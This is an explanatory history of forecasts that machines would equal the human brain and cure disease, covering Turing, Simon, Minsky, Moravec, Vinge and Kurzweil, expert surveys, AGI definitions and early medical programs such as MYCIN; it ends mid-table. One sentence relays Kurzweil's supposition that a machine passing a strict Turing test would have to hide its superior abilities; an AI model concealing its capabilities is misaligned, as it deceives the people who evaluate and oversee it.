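# Predictions that AI would match the human brain by about 2045 and cure disease, and how they have changed

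## What people expected by mid-century, and the terms involved

Researchers and futurists have been predicting when machines will equal human intelligence since the 1950s, and many of them have expected such machines to solve medicine's largest problems. The best-known date is 2045, which the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave for the singularity, his term for a transformation of human life by machine intelligence. He gave an earlier date, 2029, for a machine that matches a person. Popular accounts often combine the two predictions and add cures for disease to the same year, but forecasts about intelligence and forecasts about disease rest on different evidence and face different obstacles.

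### The 2010 survey

By 2010 most Americans held some version of both expectations. That April, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Smithsonian magazine surveyed 1,546 adults by telephone about life in 2050. According to Pew's *Life in 2050* (2010), 81% thought computers would definitely or probably be able to converse like humans by then, and 71% thought there would definitely or probably be a cure for cancer.

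Pew's interviewers read out a list of things that might or might not happen in the next 40 years and offered four answers, from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Half the sample, 779 people, heard the item "computers that can carry on a conversation just like a human being", and 28% said this would definitely happen and 53% said it probably would. The other half, 767 people, heard "There will be a cure for cancer", and 18% said definitely and 53% probably. Nobody answered both questions, so the results don't show how many people held both beliefs. Pew also didn't ask whether AI would produce the cure, so the 71% who expected one can't be cited as evidence of public faith in AI curing cancer.

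Pew likened the computer item to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Passing that test is easier than doing everything a person can do, and machines have arguably passed it decades early. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that AI can write text that is hard to tell from human writing, and cites Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

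The cancer item was also vague, because a cure can exist and still reach few patients, or work on only one kind of tumour. Pew reworded "a cure for cancer" as "Cancer will be cured" in its summary table, and opened its press release with an imagined future in which cancer "becomes a memory". These are three different outcomes, and respondents had agreed only to the first, which is the weakest.

Confidence in a cure had slipped since May 1999, when 81% expected one within 50 years. Few people seem to have linked clever machines to longer human lives. The half of the sample that heard the computer item was also asked about living to 100, and 50% said about as many people would reach that age in 2050 as did at the time, while 42% said many more would. Smithsonian's *What Will America Look Like in 2050?* remarked on this, alongside a comment from Pew's Scott Keeter that if the country has a national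 religion, "the closest thing to it is faith in technology". That faith persisted in a later survey by the same two organisations. According to MediaPost's *For Marketing Planning 50 Years Out*, 81% expected laboratories to grow replacement organs to order within 50 years, and 51% expected computers to make art indistinguishable from human work.

### Three claims about machines

"AI will match the human brain" can be a claim about hardware, that a computer will perform as many operations per second as a brain does by some estimate. It can also be a claim about performance, that a machine will do what a person can do about as well. Or people may use the phrase for the singularity, in which AI would far surpass humans.

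Kurzweil kept these apart and gave each its own date. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected supercomputers with enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal-computer-sized machines with the same capacity by about 2020. Good software models of human intelligence would follow in the mid-2020s, and by the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test. He put the singularity at around 2045, on the strength of a projection of computing power. The delay between hardware and performance was deliberate. Computing speed fixes how much arithmetic a machine can do and leaves open what program it should run, and Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" in a passage that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) quotes. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies forecasts about AI.)

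Kurzweil measures equal performance by a strict version of the Turing test. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, he says that he first gave the 2029 date in a 1999 book and stands by it. He notes that Turing never specified how to run the test, and that he and Mitch Kapor, who have a bet on the outcome, agreed on rules much harder than the usual ones. A machine that passed under those rules would have a person's command of language and common sense. He adds that it would already be far better than the best humans in most other fields, and would have to hide this to avoid giving itself away. A chatbot that fools people in a short exchange therefore does not settle the 2029 prediction.

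The singularity is harder to define. In 2005 Kurzweil described it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". In 2024 he described people merging with AI and extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In both descriptions, the singularity expected by 2045 comes well after a machine has equalled a person.

Journalists have not always used "singularity" as Kurzweil defines it. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future*, which summarised a TIME magazine profile of Kurzweil, described the singularity as the point where machines progress faster than humans, and warned that the species might be obsolete by 2045. That would make 2045 the year of human-level AI, sixteen years later than Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil has added to the confusion himself. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes him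 calling 2045 the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is not how he defines the singularity in either book.

### Three claims about medicine

Medical predictions similarly mix different claims. The most modest is that AI will help doctors and researchers, for instance by reading scans or suggesting molecules to test. A stronger claim is that AI will lead to a cure for a particular disease, so that people who would have died of it recover. The most ambitious is that AI will end disease in general, or ageing.

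Predictions that AI will help doctors, cure a disease, or end disease altogether require different evidence. A hospital can test whether software helps by comparing the diagnoses doctors make with and without it. Showing that a treatment cures a disease requires trials in patients who have it. An end to disease or ageing would have to appear in the death rates of whole populations, and that evidence would take decades to collect even if the treatment existed tomorrow.

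All three appear in the opening pages of Kurzweil's 2024 book. He lists radiology and drug discovery among the serious applications that AI has mastered, which is a generous claim about help. He predicts that within the coming decade a digital revolution in biotechnology "will cure diseases", but he names none, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. He also looks ahead to defeating ageing. In 2005 he had written that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever.

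METR is more guarded. Its guide says that AGI could greatly increase the intellectual labour available for medical research, and could automate drug discovery and clinical diagnosis. Even a large increase in labour would only help with research, which someone would still have to turn into a cure.

### Human-level AI, HLMI, FAOL and AGI

Most of the older forecasts used the term *human-level AI* for a machine that performs about as well as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The term doesn't specify whether that person is an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or whether the machine may cost more than the person does.

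Researchers who survey AI experts needed a more precise definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the third in a series run by AI Impacts. It asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive while everyone still had a job. The definition is also very demanding, because machines that fall short on even one of the remaining tasks do not meet it.

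An older questionnaire by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used "HLMI" differently, to mean a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much easier target because it covers only most professions and requires only typical human performance, so predicted dates for the two kinds of HLMI are not interchangeable.

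The AI Impacts surveys also use the term *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which applies when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, the machines need only be feasible, not adopted. The two definitions are nearly the same, yet respondents put FAOL some 70 years later, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One possibility they raise is that some respondents thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines, contrary to the wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also depart from the surveys' definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, by describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

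*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the term AI companies prefer. It roughly means AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, but there is no agreed definition. METR traces an early definition to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on international security, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner has collected later ones, including two from OpenAI.

| Who | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
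| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | Rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, and be usable wherever industry or the military would need human intelligence |
| OpenAI, in its 2018 charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy |
| OpenAI, elsewhere | Be generally smarter than humans |
| François Chollet, AI researcher | Efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data |
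| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans have |
| METR | Automate the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months |
| Sarma and colleagues | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains |

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another, so a date for AGI means very little unless the forecaster says which one applies. Gubrud's definition combines hardware speed and usefulness in a single test. METR leaves out physical work, while "most economically valuable work" presumably includes a good deal of it. METR also mentions definitions based on economic results rather than ability, such as $100 billion in profits or economic growth of 10% a year. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Scientific American's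 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the scale as running from "No AI" to "Superhuman". The same article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

### How forecasters state a date

A careful forecast includes a probability. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways to ask for one. In the fixed-years form, the researchers name a year and the respondent gives the chance that the machine will exist by then. In the fixed-probabilities form, they name chances, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent gives a year for each. The year that goes with 50% is the forecaster's *median date*.

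Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Her median date is 2045, meaning she thinks it is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. A headline might well say that she predicts it for 2045, but she would bet heavily against that or any other single year, because the 40 percentage points between her two answers are spread over fifteen years, an average of less than 3 points a year. Neither its arrival in 2032, which would surprise her a little, nor its absence in 2060 would prove her forecast wrong. Checking whether a person's probabilities are any good takes many such forecasts with known outcomes.

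One way to get a group's median date is to take the middle of its members' own median dates. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. For HLMI that year was 2047, and the average reached 10% by 2027. The average may not match anyone's opinion. If one respondent gives 90% by 2045 and another gives 10%, their average is 50%, so 2045 becomes the pair's median date even though neither thinks the odds are even.

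Forecasts often come with a condition too. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire had a similar clause. If a disaster stopped research, a forecast made on those terms would no longer apply, so nobody could fairly call it wrong. Grace and colleagues did not attach the condition to the FAOL question, which they give as another possible reason for its later dates. A world war would plainly count as a major disruption, but it is less clear whether a long slump in research funding would, and AI has been through such slumps before.

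## The first forecasts and their missed dates, 1950–1990

Most early forecasters named a date or a span of years, without probabilities or conditions, so their forecasts are easier to check than the survey answers of later decades. Nearly all of these forecasts were too early. Some of the best-known ones were also narrower than later quotations suggest, and Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), denied making the boldest one.

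### Turing's fifty years

The first well-known date comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing, a British mathematician, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer. He replaced it with the game now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) restates this as a 30% pass rate by 2000. The target is modest, since interrogators could still identify the machine correctly up to 70% of the time.

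Turing based his date partly on how long the program would take to write. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could fill that space in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He expected engineers to supply the storage in time, and they did: a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. He also suggested a quicker way, writing a much simpler program and teaching it as one would teach a child. With either method, the date depended on programmers knowing what to write. No program met the target by 2000, although language models have arguably met it since.

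### Ten years to a chess champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, set much shorter deadlines. On 14 November 1957 Simon read out their joint address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), at a banquet for specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". Computers would also discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. He gave no specific date for his largest claim, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, saying only that this would happen "in a visible future".

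Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the examples from which Simon was extrapolating. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, and another found proofs in logic. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina, a sixteenth-century composer, and a manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors. Others played fair checkers or basic chess. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples, but he thought the field was moving fast enough to justify his dates.

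Many of the first generation of AI researchers believed that great chess playing contained the core of human intellect, so whoever understood it could apply the same principles elsewhere. This account comes from a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One person who knew the game was less impressed. He recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he read the articles on the chess program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

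The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print within months. His letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), opens with mock advice to anyone who wants honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and responded to each charge. Bellman was right about the date for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline and with far more computing power than anyone had in 1957.

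### How the Logic Theorist searched

Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, the program that found proofs, with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but do not guarantee a solution. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell had become fascinated by this kind of reasoning as a physics student, in classes taught by the mathematician George Polya.

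To prove a statement C, the program first checks whether C is a known theorem with different symbols in it. If not, it looks for a known theorem of the form "if B, then C". Proving B would be enough to prove C, so the program makes B a subgoal and repeats the process. When one subgoal leads nowhere, it tries another from its list. *Allen Newell*, in This Could Be Important, calls this backward chaining because the program works backward from the goal to statements that would lead to it.

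The team's next program, the General Problem Solver, added means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, chose an operation to reduce the difference, and set a subgoal whenever it could not yet apply that operation. The method was general, but a person still had to tell the program which differences and operations mattered for each new kind of problem.

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented the Logic Theorist, a computer program, as a theory of how people think. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. But its running time rose steeply with the length of the proof, because a program with *b* options at each step has *b* to the power *d* possible sequences to consider when the solution is *d* steps long. With ten options at each step, there are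 1,000 possible sequences for a three-step solution and 10 billion for a ten-step solution.

Good heuristics cut the number of options at each step. With three options instead of ten, the ten-step problem shrinks to 59,049 sequences, which a computer can manage. But thirty steps with three options each produce about 206 trillion sequences, and a machine checking a million per second would need six and a half years to get through them. A machine a thousand times faster could search only about six steps further in the same time. Because of this growth, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion, a program could do well on a textbook exercise and be useless on a problem a few times longer, so success on small problems was a poor basis for predicting a date.

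Newell came to see these limits as the main problem. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent some thirty years after the first programs trying to overcome the inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

### Twenty years, or a generation

Simon's most quoted forecast is from a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage corporations, which he reprinted in 1965. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The deadline was 1980 or 1985, depending on which publication you count from.

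Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to divide work between people and machines by comparative advantage, the economic principle that each does what it is relatively best at, even if the other could do it better. Simon expected people to keep work that needed flexible movement over rough ground, face-to-face service, and some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that these predictions about jobs hold up remarkably well. But Simon used the word "Technologically" to separate his claim about what machines could do from the economics, and that claim failed.

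People have continued to quote the sentence. In the abstract for AAAS's 2016 talk *Smart Robots and Their Impact on Employment*, the speaker quoted it with an ellipsis in place of "within twenty years." The speaker suggested that Simon may have been right and expected machines to do a very significant fraction of human work by 2045.

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and that people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to the machines. In 1962 he put the date at 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate for nearly the same event.

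In 1961 Minsky, aged 33, wrote cautiously that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he was firmer. He was convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to machines that learned to play games, handled abstract problems and dealt with some ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s. His tone had changed well before then. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) quotes him as saying in 1982, "The AI problem is one of the hardest science has ever undertaken."

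### The *Life* magazine quotation

The boldest forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would teach itself to the level of a genius. Many other researchers told Darrach that the forecast was somewhat wishful, and fifteen years was a common estimate.

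Minsky said Darrach had made up the quotation, and he wrote a long rebuttal at the time. Other problems with Darrach's account make his denial credible. Darrach described following the robot down a corridor at the Stanford Research Institute while it looked into room after room. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

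Minsky's own expectations in 1970 are less certain. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no evidence of Minsky holding that view earlier than 1981, and he did not find a copy of the rebuttal. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of Minsky's opinion, and so is the request for fifteen years, which comes from the same reporter.

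| Forecast | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators "will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of being right after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; language models have arguably met it since |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will prove "an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
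| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will find "considerable aesthetic value" in a computer's music | 1967 | Hard to judge, since they named no critics and set no standard |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "Most theories in psychology" will be programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | "My guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | Missed; he had moved the date by 1970 |
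| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | The 1990s | Missed |
| Minsky, according to Darrach, 1970 | A machine with average human "general intelligence" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; Minsky denied saying it |

### The critics and the funding cuts

Some researchers had doubted the short deadlines from the start. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, argued in 1961 that computers would not soon match the brain. A computer can imitate any other machine, he said, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly, and nobody could describe the brain that way. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. In the same discussion, Minsky bet that a computer of the day could in time read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research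 at Bell Labs, asked him whether he would live long enough to see it.

The most thorough criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in his 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus argued that people solve problems by sensing which features of a situation matter, not by working through lists of options, and that they cope with ambiguity without first resolving it by rule. If so, faster search would not lead to general intelligence, however well it did on puzzles. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered it. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work very prescient and think it could have improved the field if he had been less hostile to its researchers.

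Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to the rule-following programs of his day. Today's language models run on digital computers, so the broader claim was wrong. He had also scorned chess programs before losing a game to one, MIT's Mac Hack, in 1967. An earlier critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, made weaker arguments. In 1961 he argued that translation needs intuition, which he thought computers could not have, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser replies that if human brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, machines might be too.

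Governments began to cut AI funding in the mid-1960s. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, could not do. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. The committee was right about the near future and the proofs were sound, but funders who concluded that machine translation or neural networks would never work were mistaken. Larger networks with more layers are not subject to the limits in the proofs, and they now do most machine translation.

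Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises and put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion. The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. At about the same time, DARPA, the American military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI. Congress had required it, through the Mansfield Amendment, to fund work with a direct military purpose.

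The slump in this period, which histories often call the first "AI winter", was uneven. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. A student who visited MIT's laboratory in 1974 found it growing explosively, and he noticed only a few years later that the simple demonstrations failed on larger problems. Expectations had fallen more clearly than budgets. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, most already expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years.

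Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser thinks investors in this boom wanted useful products and had little interest in human-level AI. He counts only three published forecasts of anything like it from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men projected when computing power would match an estimate of the brain's.

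### Medicine and the computer

Medical forecasters of the same period promised help with diagnosis and said little about cures. Their optimism began with the use of Bayesian logic in diagnosis, which *Digital Futures Past* (2019), a history in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traces to Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted. A Bayesian diagnostic program starts with how common each disease is, then adjusts the odds according to how often each disease causes the patient's symptoms.

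William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, made the boldest forecast in the same journal. In *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970), he expected computers to have their main effect by augmenting and, in some cases, "largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". He dated this change to 2000 and warned that it would bring psychological, organisational, legal and economic problems as well as technical ones. In *Life* that autumn, Darrach had written that doctors were already beginning to rely on computer diagnosis.

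The best-known attempt to build such a program was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred rules of the form "if these facts hold, then conclude this". Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards. To recommend a drug, it had to establish whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment, so it searched for rules that could settle that. Those rules might depend on the shape of the bacteria or the source of the sample, so it then searched for rules about those facts. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

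Medical evidence is rarely certain, so each rule in MYCIN had a number for the strength of its conclusion. If one rule pointed to an organism with strength 0.6 and another pointed to the same organism with strength 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.76. Each additional supporting rule moved the score part of the way to 1, which represented certainty. MYCIN accepted a conclusion once its score passed a threshold.

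Victor Yu and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments chosen by MYCIN and nine human prescribers, without knowing which came from the computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, while the five Stanford faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best of the faculty by only two. The result supports the claim that MYCIN did about as well as specialists on this one disease, and it also shows how often specialists disagreed about the right treatment. However, the judges assessed prescriptions on paper, so the test could not show whether patients would have done better with MYCIN's choices.

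MYCIN never entered routine care, partly because a doctor had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, many about facts already in the patient's notes. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), a reassessment that Schwartz wrote with two computer scientists, describes deeper problems. Whoever adds a rule has to foresee how it will interact with all the others, and as a system grows, new rules interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to repair. The rules also record what experts do but not why they do it. Systems built this way succeeded mainly outside medicine, on narrow tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as finding faults in telephone lines.

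INTERNIST-I, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases. It scored each match by how often the disease produces the finding, how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and how serious the finding is. It could also set some diseases aside while it compared others, which helped when a patient had more than one disease. But programs of this type could not follow an illness as it changed, account for how one disease alters the signs of another, or explain their conclusions. Schwartz and his co-authors thought INTERNIST's database might be more useful as a reference book, or as a checklist of possibilities a doctor had overlooked.

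By 1987 researchers had moved on to programs that reasoned about the causes of disease. These handled complicated cases better, but were impractically slow if they examined every case in full detail. Schwartz and colleagues conceded that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. They still kept the original date, writing that with continued research it still seemed possible that a range of programs would greatly assist physicians by 2000, though "highly unlikely" much earlier. The new forecast was more modest, since it no longer predicted that programs would replace any part of a doctor's thinking.

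## How the year 2045 was calculated, 1988–2005

Forecasters who worked from computing power, such as Hans Moravec, estimated how fast a computer had to be to do a brain's work and how quickly the price of that speed was falling. They extended the price trend to the year when a machine that fast would be affordable, and used that year as their forecast. Ray Kurzweil used the same method, but he reached 2045 by extending the trend far beyond the speed of one brain.

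### Moravec and the retina

Moravec took up the question in the early 1970s while writing programs for stereoscopic vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his laboratory's mainframe was much too slow for even that small part of what a nervous system does. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and concluded that a machine would need about a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers had.

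For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec made a more careful estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs did the same job, so he could count the instructions they used. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives a later version of the calculation. The retina checks about a million patches of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to check each patch, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second.

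He then scaled this up to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so his estimate rose to 100 trillion (10¹⁴).

Both versions assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing as the retina, relative to its size or number of neurons. Nobody could check this for the regions that handle planning or language, because there was no program doing the same work whose instructions could be counted.

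Moravec's date changed along with his estimate. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million cheap processors and reach a trillion operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for this, and he allowed 20 years for a single supercomputer. In *Mind Children* he gave up on special projects and predicted that a $10,000 computer would be fast enough in 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he raised his target to ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but the date stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

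In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that computers powerful enough to do so would arrive in the 2020s. He argued that AI tends to improve as quickly as its researchers get faster computers, but he still allowed time for the programs to catch up with the hardware. His article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with 100 trillion instructions per second will start to rival human intelligence.

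### Vinge's range

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his forecast on the hardware trend without estimating the brain's speed. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge named dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

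Vinge allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become intelligent by itself, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the human mind. All but the biological route depended on better hardware.

Vinge used "singularity" for what follows once something is more intelligent than people, so his date is comparable with Kurzweil's date of 2029, not 2045. Much of their apparent disagreement is about what the word means.

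### Kurzweil's growth curve

Kurzweil added a theory of why computing gets cheaper. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he argued that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth forms a straight line, and the plot curved upwards. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

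In his mathematical model, Kurzweil first assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to engineers' knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Both then grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. He next assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially and speeds up the learning. The doubling time then keeps shrinking, which he calls double exponential growth. His published algebra for this step contains an error, since the last equation does not describe double exponential growth, although the curve he fitted to the 49 machines does.

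Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any one technology eventually ends, as it does for rabbits that fill a new habitat. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counted it as the fifth in a series that began with mechanical calculators, and he expected a sixth technology to take over, probably three-dimensional circuits built from carbon nanotubes. Chipmakers have since stacked some components in layers, but computers still run on silicon.

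From this curve he calculated that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and that of the whole human race in about 2049. He did not give 2045 as a date in that analysis.

### Estimates of the brain's speed

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ computations per second (cps). In *The Singularity Is Near*, he preferred to estimate the computation needed to reproduce the function of a brain region, as Moravec had, and he compared three such estimates.

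The first estimate, scaled up from Moravec's work on the retina, was about 10¹⁴ calculations per second (cps) for the whole brain. The second was based on Lloyd Watts's software, which located sounds about as well as people do. Watts estimated that this took 10¹¹ cps. The parts of the brain that do the same job contain at least 0.1% of its neurons, so the whole brain would again need around 10¹⁴ cps. The third was based on a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. The simulation needed 10⁸ cps, or 10,000 per neuron, which implies 10¹⁵ cps for a brain of 100 billion neurons.

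Kurzweil thought the agreement between these figures supported them, and he raised the estimate to 10¹⁶ to be careful. But the figures came from three brain regions that researchers already understood well enough to imitate. All three regions deal with sensation or movement, and the cerebellum repeats one wiring pattern billions of times. If the less familiar regions work differently, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

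He also gave a much higher figure, 10¹⁹ cps, for copying a particular person's mind, because that might require simulating the behaviour of each neuron and its connections.

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed for Open Philanthropy how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹. His central figure is close to Kurzweil's, but his upper figure is a million times higher.

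| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | 10¹² |
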